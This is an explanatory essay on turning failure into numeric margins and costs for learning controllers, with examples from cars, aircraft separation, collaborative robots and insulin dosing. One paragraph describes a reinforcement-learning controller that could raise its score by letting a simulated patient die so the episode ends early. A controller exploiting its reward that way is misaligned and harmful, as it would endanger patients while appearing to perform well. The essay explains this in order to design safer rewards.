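# Encoding what counts as failure as a numeric margin for learning systems

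## What it means to give failure a number

Engineers who want a learning system to avoid failure must first express failure as a number. They usually use a signed margin, a function that assigns each situation a number that is positive if the situation is acceptable, negative if it is a failure, and zero at the boundary. An alternative is a cost, a penalty the system receives whenever it breaks a rule. Both tools come from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Most worked examples involve physical systems such as cars, aircraft and robot arms, though *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposed extending the same methods to conversations between people and chatbots.

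A pupil told by a driving instructor "don't hit the wall" already knows what a wall is and that half a metre away is worse than five. A reinforcement learning program starts with none of that knowledge. It tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its settings so that better numbers become more frequent, so anything that isn't reflected in the number has no effect on what the program learns.

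The number could simply be 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. A program can learn from such a score, but the score is the same for a car fifty metres from a wall and a car half a metre from it. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) made a similar complaint in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* about an older way of computing danger, which used the shortest time to a collision. That function is constant outside the dangerous region, so it doesn't help in choosing an action while a collision can still be avoided.

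### States, policies and sets

A *state* is everything the system's model takes into account about the situation at one moment. For a car approaching a wall, distance and speed are enough. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its action in each state.

The *failure set* contains the states that already count as failures. Fisac, in the lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describes them as the unacceptable states. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) summarises the standard procedure, in which a domain expert specifies the failure set and the rest is computed. The expert specifies it through a *margin function*, which is negative inside the set, positive outside it, and zero on its *boundary*, also called the zero level set.

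A robot can usually stay safe by never moving, so most tasks also require it to reach a goal. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) therefore pairs the failure set with a *target set*, the states that count as having reached the goal. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated lunar lander, the failure set is the terrain and the edges of the screen, and the target set is a square region where the craft should end up. A *target margin* describes the target set the way the margin function describes the failure set, except that it is positive inside its set and negative outside.

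It is not enough to check the two sets separately. A car facing a wall with a parking bay behind it can stop in time, and it can also get to the bay if nobody minds about the wall, but it cannot do both. Hsu and colleagues define the states that matter as those from which a single course of action reaches the target without touching the failure set beforehand. (They also use the opposite sign, so that failure is positive. Multiplying by −1 converts their formulas, and each minimum becomes a maximum.)

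### A car and a wall

A car is d metres from a wall and moves straight towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it at up to 5 m/s². The state is the pair (d, v), and the margin is d. The model lets d fall below zero to represent a crash, so the failed states are those with negative d.

Braking from speed v takes v/5 seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/10 metres before it stops. If the driver brakes as hard as possible from this moment on, the smallest distance the car will ever have from the wall is therefore

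V(d, v) = d − v²/10.

The *safety value* of a state is the lowest margin the system will ever meet from that state if it acts as safely as it can. At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from the wall, its margin is 8 but its safety value is −2. The car has not failed yet, but failure is already unavoidable, because even if the driver brakes at once, it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

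| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Margin | Safety value | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 2 | safe |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 | safe |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | −2 | doomed, not yet failed |
| 30 | 20 | 30 | −10 | doomed, not yet failed |

Two of these cars have the same margin, but one is headed for failure and the other isn't. The car with the largest margin has the worst safety value. This happens because the margin measures only the present and doesn't account for speed.

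States with a negative safety value make up the *unsafe set*, from which the system can no longer avoid failure. It contains the failure set and usually many other states. The states outside it, from which some policy can avoid failure forever, make up the *safe set*. Control engineers also call the unsafe set the backward reachable tube, because they find it by working backwards from failure. Its size depends on facts that the margin doesn't include, such as how hard the car can brake. If rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 20 metres instead of 10 to stop from 10 m/s, so the unsafe set grows even though the failure set stays the same.

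Mitchell and colleagues drew the same distinction for aircraft. Two planes count as "in collision" once they are within the five miles of horizontal separation that American regulations require, so failure in this case is a breach of a rule and the planes need not touch. The states that lead there extend many miles in front of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, since it is always moving forward. (Readers who go to the paper should know that its "target set" is the failure set, the thing to be kept away from.)

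Failures without a convenient distance to measure have the same structure. For the robot arm that Nakamura and colleagues used to pick up an open bag of sweets, the failure set contains the states in which sweets have already spilled. The unsafe set also includes the moment just after the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag upwards, when slowing down or tilting the bag will no longer help. A formula for spilled sweets is hard to write, so the researchers learned the margin from labelled images. In a hypothetical dialogue from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food and the chatbot recommends using a bowl. The harm this reply makes possible comes several steps later, when the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave.

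### Working backwards from failure

School physics supplied the safety value for the car. Most systems have no such formula, and researchers compute the value from a recursion, a rule that defines the value of each state through the value of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over actions of V(next state) }.

The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the lowest margin that follows the best available action.

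We can check the recursion with the car, using one-second steps and starting 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. If the driver brakes, the car covers 7.5 metres and slows to 5 m/s, which leaves it 4.5 metres from the wall with a safety value of 4.5 − 2.5 = 2. If the driver coasts, the car ends up 2 metres away, still at 10 m/s, with a safety value of −8. Braking gives the higher value, 2. The smaller of that and the current distance, 12, is 2, which agrees with the formula. The recursion also yields a policy, which is to choose, in every state, the action whose next state has the highest safety value.

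A computer can find V by first guessing that it equals the margin everywhere and then applying the rule repeatedly. For the car at 8 metres and 10 m/s, the first guess is 8. Applying the rule once lowers it to 0.5, the distance left after a second of hard braking. Applying it again lowers it to −2, because the value of the next state now reflects the collision. Further repetition changes nothing. Across all states, each application spreads negative values one step further back from the failure set, until every state from which failure is unavoidable has a negative value.

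The minimum also makes failure permanent, because a trajectory that enters the failure set and then leaves it keeps a negative score. Mitchell and colleagues had to guard against this case explicitly. They treated safety as a pursuit game in which one player steers away from the collision and the other, representing an adversary or disturbances and modelling errors, steers towards it. Scoring only the final state would have let the evading player enter the collision set and leave before the end, so they let the opponent freeze the motion.

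Later work on learned safety cites Mitchell and colleagues' version of reachability analysis, usually under the name Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the type of differential equation it solves. The method is practical only for systems with few dimensions, because it stores values on a grid over all states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Mitchell and colleagues reported that one to three dimensions ran interactively and that four or five were slow but feasible. Nearly twenty years later, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) still put the practical limit for grids at six dimensions.

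Reinforcement learning can handle far larger problems, but its standard methods add up rewards over time, and a sum is the wrong measure of safety. Suppose one car's margin is 50, 40, 30, 20 and then −2 over five seconds, while another's stays at 10. The first car has the higher sum, 138 to 50, even though it crashed. Comparing their minimum margins, −2 and 10, correctly ranks the second car as safer.

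Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, joined the two fields by replacing the sum with the minimum in ordinary learning algorithms. They had to add a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, because the plain recursion is not a contraction, meaning that applying it repeatedly may not bring different first guesses to the same answer (*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 dimensions, and checked the results against exact solutions where available. The undiscounted recursion still defines the value that such programs approximate, and *CrossSafe* (2026), on safety filters for different robot bodies, begins from it. Learning made larger systems tractable but gave up certainty,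 because a learned safety value is an estimate. Ganai and colleagues list verifying that the approximation has not undone the guarantee among the open challenges.

### Costs and budgets

Constrained reinforcement learning grew up separately. It starts from an ordinary reward, such as progress along the road, and adds a *cost function*, a number charged at each step for violating a constraint. The system should collect as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays within a *budget* B:

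E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ B,

where cₜ is the cost at step t and E stands for the average over all the ways a run might go. The formal name is a constrained Markov decision process, a model made of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states, with limits on cost added. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, who brought the framework to neural-network policies, refer to Altman's 1999 treatment as the standard one. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) also credits earlier work by Kallenberg in 1983 and Ross in 1985.

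Achiam and colleagues favour constraints because it can be easier to specify a reward and some constraints than to design one reward that produces all the right behaviour. Their example is an industrial robot arm that must learn to assemble a product without injuring the people near it. A designer using a single reward has to decide how many finished products are worth one injury, whereas a constraint lets the designer set a limit on injuries and use the reward only for production. Bajcsy and Fisac similarly separate human values, which belong in the objective, from critical human needs, which belong in constraints that must hold at all times.

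For the car, the cost might be 1 at the step where it hits the wall, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. Costs of this sort are never negative, so safe driving cannot cancel a crash. But the budget limits the average cost per drive, so a policy that crashes once in every hundred drives meets a budget of 0.01. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a limit on expected cumulative cost does not make each individual action safe.

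A state can also be bad even though its current cost is zero. The car at 8 metres and 10 m/s has incurred no cost so far. For this reason, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, distinguish instantaneous safety from persistent safety, and call a state unrecoverable if no sequence of future actions can prevent an eventual violation. Their method extends the idea of an unsafe set to budgets. It estimates the smallest total cost that any policy could achieve from each state, and counts the state as safe only if that total fits within the budget. For the car at 8 metres, the smallest achievable total is 1 (leaving discounting aside), so the state is unsafe under any budget below 1.

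### What a safety filter does

Engineers can use a safety value to supervise a human driver or a policy that somebody else designed. A *safety filter* checks the actions another policy proposes and replaces those that would lead to failure. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies the idea to motor racing, describes the filter as a supervisory scheme that monitors continuously and intervenes only when necessary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, divides the filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention mechanism that supplies a different one.

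The simplest filter, which Nakamura and colleagues describe, switches between two policies. The ordinary policy is in control while the safety value is above zero, and the safety policy takes over when the value is about to cross zero. For a car that approaches the wall at a steady 10 m/s, the filter does nothing at 30 metres or at 15, and applies full braking at 10. A filter that used the margin instead of the safety value would not brake until the distance was zero.

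Ten metres is also the latest point at which the filter can act, with no room for error. *Physical AI* notes that safe switching needs up-to-date estimates of the state and enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. If the car's sensors and brakes together take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 2 metres before it begins to slow, so the filter has to act at 12 metres.

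## Choosing what to measure and where to draw the line

The obvious margin for the car in front of the wall was its distance from the wall. Most safety rules don't specify such a quantity. American aviation law requires pilots to pass "well clear" of each other, and a factory may promise that its robots won't hurt the people beside them. Someone then has to choose a quantity to represent the harm and the value at which failure begins. Aviation authorities, industrial standards bodies and diabetes researchers have each done this, using very different kinds of evidence. Engineers now build the resulting numbers into controllers that a computer optimises or trains.

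### Keeping "well clear" of other aircraft

The regulations never define "well clear", so pilots judge it by looking out of the window. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to do this, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft with sensors and recommends manoeuvres. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago pointed out in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* (2015) that such a system can satisfy the legal duty to stay well clear only once somebody has defined the term as a quantity.

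A research panel coordinated parallel studies by NASA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It recommended a definition to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and to a committee of RTCA, an organisation in which companies, government and universities write aviation standards together. Both commented, and a consensus followed. Thipphavong, Cone and Lee set out the result in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2017). An uncrewed aircraft has lost well clear when three conditions hold at once:

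- the two aircraft are less than 450 feet apart in altitude;
- they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally if both keep their present course and speed;
- the estimated time to their closest approach, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

Plain tau is the distance between two aircraft divided by the speed at which they are closing, and it works badly for aircraft that fly almost side by side. Two aircraft 3,900 feet apart that drift together at 10 feet per second have a tau of 390 seconds, more than six minutes, yet a single turn could put them on a collision course with little warning. The designers of TCAS, the collision warning system on large passenger aircraft, had already met this problem and solved it by adding a minimum distance D. The drone standard borrows their formula:

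modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × c) when r is greater than D, and 0 otherwise,

where r is the horizontal distance, c is the closing speed and D is 4,000 feet. The drifting pair now scores 0 and meets the time condition immediately. For two aircraft closing at 300 feet per second (about 178 knots), modified tau falls to 35 seconds when they are some 11,850 feet apart. At double that closing speed it does so at about 21,700 feet. The boundary moves outwards as speed rises, whereas the car's failure boundary stayed at the wall however fast the car was going.

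The altitude condition has no such correction. An aircraft 600 feet above a drone and descending at 2,000 feet per minute counts as well clear, but may lose that status 4.5 seconds later.

To choose the sizes, the researchers needed a worse event to measure against. Aviation already had one, the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The 2025 review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Katz, Moss and colleagues, traces these dimensions to the typical shapes and sizes of crewed aircraft. Other researchers have since proposed smaller volumes for small drones. By current estimates, fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions would be an actual collision. The measure is popular partly because a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point and count these events without data on wingspans.

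The panel required that the chance of a near mid-air collision be under 5% once two aircraft had lost well clear. The definition it chose achieved 2.2%, according to *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid*, a Lincoln Laboratory briefing (Serres, 2019). Collision risk alone did not require a volume that large. The figure of 4,000 feet also reflects the panel's aim of keeping drones far enough away that they wouldn't set off TCAS in a passenger aircraft, whose crew would then have to climb or descend for a drone that was about to turn away anyway. *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft* (Chen, Gill and colleagues) explains that the volume therefore encloses nearly all the positions in which TCAS would issue such an instruction.

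The size of the volume also affected which drones could fly. A drone has to detect other aircraft well before they reach the boundary, so a large volume requires a powerful radar, and the one in the standard weighs over 50 pounds, too much for many drones to carry. The radar is mainly for finding aircraft without transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. These aircraft have no TCAS to set off, so researchers from NASA, Lincoln Laboratory and two companies compared four smaller volumes for encounters with them, all 450 feet high. They simulated a million encounters for smaller drones and another million for larger ones.

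NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) gives the chance of a near mid-air collision after a loss of well clear for each of the four. The last column of the table comes from Serres's results for smaller drones, and the 2.2% in the bottom row comes from the panel's 2015 work.

| Horizontal distance (ft) | Time (s) | Near mid-air collision after loss of well clear, nobody avoiding | Near mid-air collisions with avoidance, per 100 without |
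|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 | 5% | 2.1 |
| 2,200 | none | 5% | 2.1 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 6.9% | 2.8 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 3.7% | 1.6 |
| 4,000 (original) | 35 | 2.2% | 2.8 |

Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the figures in the last column, so the largest volume gave no measurable safety benefit. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors. When the researchers cut the sensor range to two nautical miles, the original volume did much worse, presumably because the other aircraft was often near or past the boundary before the drone could detect it. The committee chose a cylinder of 2,200 feet by 450 feet, with no time condition. AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reported that the research panel chose a cylinder of 2,000 feet by 250 feet for the smallest drones. The legal term "well clear" now has three numerical definitions, depending on what is flying and what it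 might meet. The RTCA committee is still working, and RTCA (2026) approved new terms of reference for it in March.

### From a volume to a table of costs

ACAS X, the family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, is an example of an optimiser using such a volume. TCAS follows a long list of if-then rules. ACAS X instead looks up the current state in a table that lists a penalty for every available instruction, and picks the instruction with the lowest penalty. For vertical manoeuvres, the state consists of the difference in altitude, the two climb rates, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

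Engineers fill in the table by working backwards from the moment of closest approach, as the recursion in the previous section did from the wall, but ACAS X adds up expected costs instead of taking a minimum. The large cost applies to near mid-air collisions, and *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) confirms that the designers used the standard 500-by-100-foot definition. Katz and colleagues list the smaller costs, which apply when the system issues an instruction, strengthens it or reverses it.

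These smaller penalties matter as much as the volume. Suppose, hypothetically, that the penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.01 for an alert. An alert is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. If the designers raise the alert penalty to 0.03, the alert must lower that chance by more than three points, so the system will tend to wait longer before alerting, and the aircraft will behave differently even though the boundary is the same.

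In part of the table, the optimal choice is to issue no instruction even though a collision is imminent, because neither climbing nor descending can still prevent it and an alert would only add a penalty. Those states already lie in the unsafe set. A pilot might prefer a useless warning to none, but the cost function has no term for that preference.

The designers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between simulation and adjustment. They had to find a balance between safety and unnecessary alerts that the FAA, its European counterparts, manufacturers and pilots' associations would all accept, so the weights partly reflect negotiation as well as physics. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X, which RTCA had recently accepted as the successor to TCAS, gave roughly half as many alerts as TCAS on one set of simulated encounters (121,267 against 252,656) and was safer overall.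 The version for large uncrewed aircraft also gives alerts about well clear, as *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) notes, so a single system can now use both boundaries.

### Robots that touch people

In a factory where robots work beside people without a fence, some contact is inevitable, so someone must decide how hard a robot may push. Researchers can't injure volunteers to find the limit. The research institute of DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance association, first searched the literature and databases for injuries caused by external mechanical strain. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how the institute then worked with the medical faculty of the University of Mainz to map human pain thresholds. The researchers slowly pressed a small, angular plunger against different parts of volunteers' bodies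 to find the force and pressure at which pain began.

Their figures went into ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots calls the values conservative. Pain normally starts well before tissue damage, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should be well short of causing injury.

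The table limits both force and pressure because either can be harmful when the other is not. A push of 50 newtons, about the weight of five litres of water, exerts 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a padded surface of 5 cm². If the same push comes from a 0.05 cm² edge, the pressure is a hundred times higher. The specification also distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot bumps into a hand that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the hand against something. People can tolerate a good deal of transient contact, but a much smaller force can do serious damage when the hand is clamped.

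A learning system that controls the robot could be penalized whenever the force it predicts exceeds the limit for the body part in its path. The limit for a hand depends on whether there is a table behind it, so the state has to include the person's surroundings as well as the robot's speed and position. Engineers also need to measure contact consistently, and ISO's *Robotics* (2023) sets out test methods, with requirements for the sensors and their calibration.

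Nelson Shea shows what the limits leave out by asking about a weak, force-limited robot holding a knife. The arm may meet the force limit, but the knife is plainly dangerous. The specification also applies only to industrial robots, and its pain thresholds come from measurements of single contacts, which are weak evidence of how hundreds of nudges a day would affect a worker.

The status of ISO/TS 15066 has become confusing. ISO published a new edition of its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. According to Inmotion's *Collaborative Robot Safety Standards*, a vendor's guide, the second part of the new edition has absorbed ISO/TS 15066, so the contact limits now belong to the core standard. But ISO still lists the 2016 specification as published, with a revision under way since June 2025, and ANSI sells it alongside the new edition in its *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*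 package. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* entry lists a successor, ISO 15066-1, that will deal specifically with biomechanical thresholds and data. An engineer who encodes the limits today should record which document they came from.

### Blood sugar that is too low or too high

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin to lower their blood sugar. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours, while too little lets blood sugar rise, which does most of its damage over years. An insulin pump's controller has to avoid both.

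*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) takes its blood glucose thresholds from the 2026 edition of the American Diabetes Association's *Standards of Care in Diabetes*. Glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is low and below 54 is severely low, while glucose above 180 is high and above 250 is severely high. The two lower thresholds have a physiological basis. At around 70, the body of a person without diabetes begins to release hormones that raise glucose, and at around 54 the brain starts to run short of fuel.

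A set of thresholds doesn't yet determine how bad 60 is compared with 200. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia had proposed an answer to this in the 1990s, long before anyone trained a neural network to dose insulin. Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues applied it in *Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data* (2000) to the home blood tests of 96 adults, 43 of whom had recently suffered severe low blood sugar. With BG for blood glucose, the function is

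risk = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381))².

The logarithm stretches the narrow range of low values and compresses the wide range of high ones. The score is 0 at 112.5 mg/dL and rises on either side, to about 100 at 20 and at 600. The usual lower and upper limits, 70 and 180, count as equally bad. Their scores are 7.8 and 7.7, and the small difference comes from rounding in the constants.

That equality follows from how the scale's constants were chosen, not from a medical finding. They were set by assuming that 70 and 180 should lie equally far from the centre, and that 20 and 600 should too. The symmetry lets statisticians analyse both sides of the scale with the same tools, and Kovatchev's method also keeps separate averages for low and high readings. But a controller that minimises only the total treats low and high readings with the same score as interchangeable. On this scale 54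 mg/dL scores 18.5, the same as about 232, so moving a patient from an hour at 54 to an hour at 232 wouldn't improve the total, though few clinicians would consider the two equally bad.

Other functions set different rates. One by Magni and colleagues has the same form but the constants 3.35506, 0.8353 and 3.7932, which move the lowest risk to about 139 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues build a cost directly on the clinical thresholds:

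cost = 3 × (70 − BG)/20 + 10 × ((54 − BG)/20)² + (BG − 180)/50 + 4 × ((BG − 250)/50)²,

where each bracket counts only if it is positive. They also add small terms for glucose that is rising while already high or falling fast, and scale the total by 0.35. The table leaves out these additions and the scaling. The absolute sizes in different columns aren't comparable, but the proportions within a column are.

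| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev | Magni | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 18.5 | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22.3 | 0 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| High value as bad as 54 | about 232 | about 368 | about 270 |

Kovatchev's function ranks 250 as worse than 54, while the other two rank 54 as worse. Later clinical practice also tends to treat lows as worse. Sutter Health's *Data Overload in Diabetes Care?* describes the Glycemia Risk Index, which Kovatchev helped to develop. The index weights each percentage point of time a patient spends very low by 3.0 and each point spent very high by 1.6.

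Researchers have used all these shapes to train controllers. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) takes Kovatchev's risk as the cost and searches for the policy with the smallest total. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) uses Magni's function. Its researchers also tried the time spent in the normal range and the distance from a target value, but found that Magni's function worked best and led to less low blood sugar. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) seems to conflict with this finding, since Magni's function was among those that agreed least with clinical measures of time in range and time below it. But that comparison used totals over recorded patient-days, whereas the earlier finding came from trained controllers, which is more direct evidence about what a reward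 produces. The 2023 researchers also tested a reward that depended only on whether glucose was in range. It carried too little information about high values, and some controllers failed to bring glucose down after meals.

Several designers add a much larger penalty for extreme glucose values. The 2020 work on Magni's function uses a penalty of 100,000 for glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. Without it, a controller that receives a negative reward at every step could score better by letting the simulated patient reach a lethal state, which ends the simulation early. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) combines Kovatchev's risk with a penalty of 15,000 at or below 39 mg/dL. Neither 10 nor 39 is among the clinical thresholds that Kwon and colleagues use.

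Published formulas can contain misprints. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) prints Kovatchev's function with a bracket in the wrong place, so that 1.509 multiplies only the logarithm. As printed, the formula gives the lowest risk at about 25 mg/dL, a life-threatening level. The 2020 paper that minimises Kovatchev's risk prints a different factor in front of the square, which rescales every score but leaves the minimum in the right place. Evaluating the function at 70, 112.5 and 180 mg/dL quickly exposes the misplaced bracket.

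Kovatchev's and Magni's functions both depend on a single glucose reading. They leave out injected insulin that has not yet acted, which plays the same role as the car's speed. Depending on how much of that insulin remains, a reading of 110 can be safe or the start of a dangerous fall. To account for this, Kwon and colleagues predict glucose for the next two hours with and without the proposed dose, and reward the controller for the difference in risk.

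### A procedure for setting a threshold

These institutions followed the same steps without a common manual. They named the harm, found something measurable that comes before it, set a threshold from evidence and, with varying care, recorded what the number did not measure.

The precursor must be close enough to the harm to matter, but it must also appear early and often enough for researchers to study and for a controller to act on, and these requirements conflict. Near misses are at least ten times as common as collisions, so a simulation of a given size contains many more of them. Researchers can ethically cause mild pain in a volunteer but not a fracture. Some harms, including many that AI agents could cause, have no agreed precursor yet.

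Evidence can then establish how risk changes with the measured quantity, but people have to decide how much risk is acceptable. They chose 5% for well clear, and the onset of pain over the onset of injury. Kovatchev also chose to make 70 and 180 symmetric, although constants with three decimal places make the symmetry look like a measurement.

Recording the reasons for a threshold lets others correct it later. The RTCA committee could shrink the well-clear volume for aircraft without transponders because earlier researchers had stated that TCAS alerts accounted for much of its size. The committee could not have told from the 4,000-foot figure alone which part of it was still needed.

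The record should also keep the threshold for failure separate from any buffer that engineers add to it. Kwon and colleagues define failure as glucose below 70 mg/dL, but their safety filter penalises any dose after which it predicts a value below 80. The extra 10 mg/dL is about twice the typical error of their prediction model. If there is, say, a 95% chance that the model overestimates glucose by no more than the buffer, then a dose that passes the check has at least a 95% chance of keeping the patient above 70 over the prediction period. The alerting software in Chen and colleagues' simulations similarly multiplied the horizontal well-clear distance by 1.52, to allow for sensor error and for aircraft that turn unexpectedly. Such buffers depend on the equipment and can shrink when it improves. An engineer who finds only "80" in the code can't tell how much of it is buffer and how much is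 a threshold set by the human body.

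## Writing the line as a signed function

A threshold on a single quantity can be turned into a margin by subtraction. If failure means blood glucose (BG) below 70 mg/dL, the margin is BG − 70. Margins for obstacles or for rules with several conditions take more work, but engineers build them from a few simple operations.

### Signed distance

The usual margin for an obstacle is the *signed distance*, which is the distance to the nearest point on the obstacle's surface, counted as negative inside the obstacle. A robot 3 metres from the centre of a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre has a margin of 2. A simulated robot that ends up inside the pillar, 0.4 metres from the centre, has a margin of −0.6. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define signed distance for any set and any measure of distance, so the states don't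 have to be positions in a room.

The ordinary distance between a robot and an obstacle is zero whenever they touch or overlap, so it can't distinguish a scrape from a deep collision. *Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation among Polytopic Sets* (2025) therefore uses this distance minus the penetration depth, which is roughly the shortest shift that would separate the two.

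The signed function also has to account for the robot's size. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, enlarge a rectangular obstacle by the dimensions of a rectangular robot so they can treat the robot as a point.

### Combining requirements

If a robot must stay clear of two pillars, its margin is the minimum of its signed distances to them. If those distances are 2 metres and 0.3 metres, the margin is 0.3 metres. Failure means hitting the first pillar or the second, but that "or" can mislead because the margin describes acceptable states, in which the robot is clear of the first and the second.

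The maximum is positive when at least one condition holds. Molnar and Ames use it for their rectangle, where a point is outside if it is to the left, right, above or below. A point 2 metres to the left of a box 4 metres wide has a margin of 2 for "left" and −6 for "right", and the maximum is 2. The minimum would be negative everywhere, since no point can be both left and right of the box.

Negating a signed function gives a margin for the complement of the set where it is positive. For example, if a function is positive inside a parking bay, its negative is a margin for staying out of the bay.

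These combinations always have the right sign, but they aren't always true distances. A point 3 metres beyond one side of the box and 4 metres beyond the adjacent side is 5 metres from the corner, but the maximum gives 4.

Engineers can also nest the operations. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) writes "at least two of these three" as the maximum of three minimums, one for each pair. Suppose a robot needs two of three beacons in range to know where it is, and the margins are 4, −1 and 2. The pairs' minimums are −1, −1 and 2, so the combined margin is 2, the second-largest of the three original margins.

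Minimums and maximums have a kink wherever one margin takes over from another. As *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) warns, a controller that optimises with such a function may make sudden jumps. Molnar and Ames replace the maximum of N margins with a smooth approximation,

(1/κ) × ln(e^(κm₁) + … + e^(κm_N)),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most (ln N)/κ. A larger κ makes it more accurate and brings the sharp corner back. With four sides and κ = 2, the excess can be as much as 0.69, so some points inside the rectangle would count as outside. Subtracting 0.69 everywhere rules this out but gives up more free space than necessary. Only two sides meet at each corner, so Molnar and Ames subtract (ln 2)/κ, about 0.35. The matching approximation of the minimum errs downwards and is cautious without any correction.

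### Metres and radians

A walking robot might have 0.5 metres of clearance from a wall and be able to tilt another 0.1 radians before it falls. The minimum of the two numbers is 0.1, so the tilt determines the margin, although it may not be more urgent. If the tilt is measured in degrees, the 0.1 becomes 5.7 and the clearance determines the margin, even though the robot hasn't moved.

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, note that a number combining different physical units has no direct physical interpretation, and suggest normalising, for example by dividing each quantity by its known operating range. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot whose position (0 to 10) must exceed 5 and whose battery level (0 to 100) must exceed 30. At position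 6, the combined margin is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100. If each margin is divided by its quantity's range, the position margin becomes 0.1, and the battery determines the combined margin whenever it is below 40.

For the walking robot, the choice of scale decides which constraint dominates:

| How the margins are expressed | Clearance | Tilt | Smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|
| metres and radians | 0.5 | 0.1 | tilt |
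| metres and degrees | 0.5 | 5.7 | clearance |
| divided by 2 m and 0.2 rad | 0.25 | 0.5 | clearance |
| divided by 1 m and 0.5 rad | 0.5 | 0.2 | tilt |

All four rows have the same boundary, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Molnar and Ames extend this to any continuous, strictly increasing function that maps zero to zero. The unsafe set also stays the same, because the recursion for the safety value uses only minimums and maximums.

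Rescaling does change the ranking of acceptable states. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), which rescales scores to between 0 and 1, cautions that the run with the lower scaled score may not be the one closer to violation in absolute terms. Scaling by operating ranges makes margins similar in size, but a tenth of one range may not be as urgent as a tenth of another. A designer who wants equal margins to mean equal urgency has to choose the scales for that purpose. The scales also affect what a program learns, as a later section explains.

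### Swerving on a slippery road

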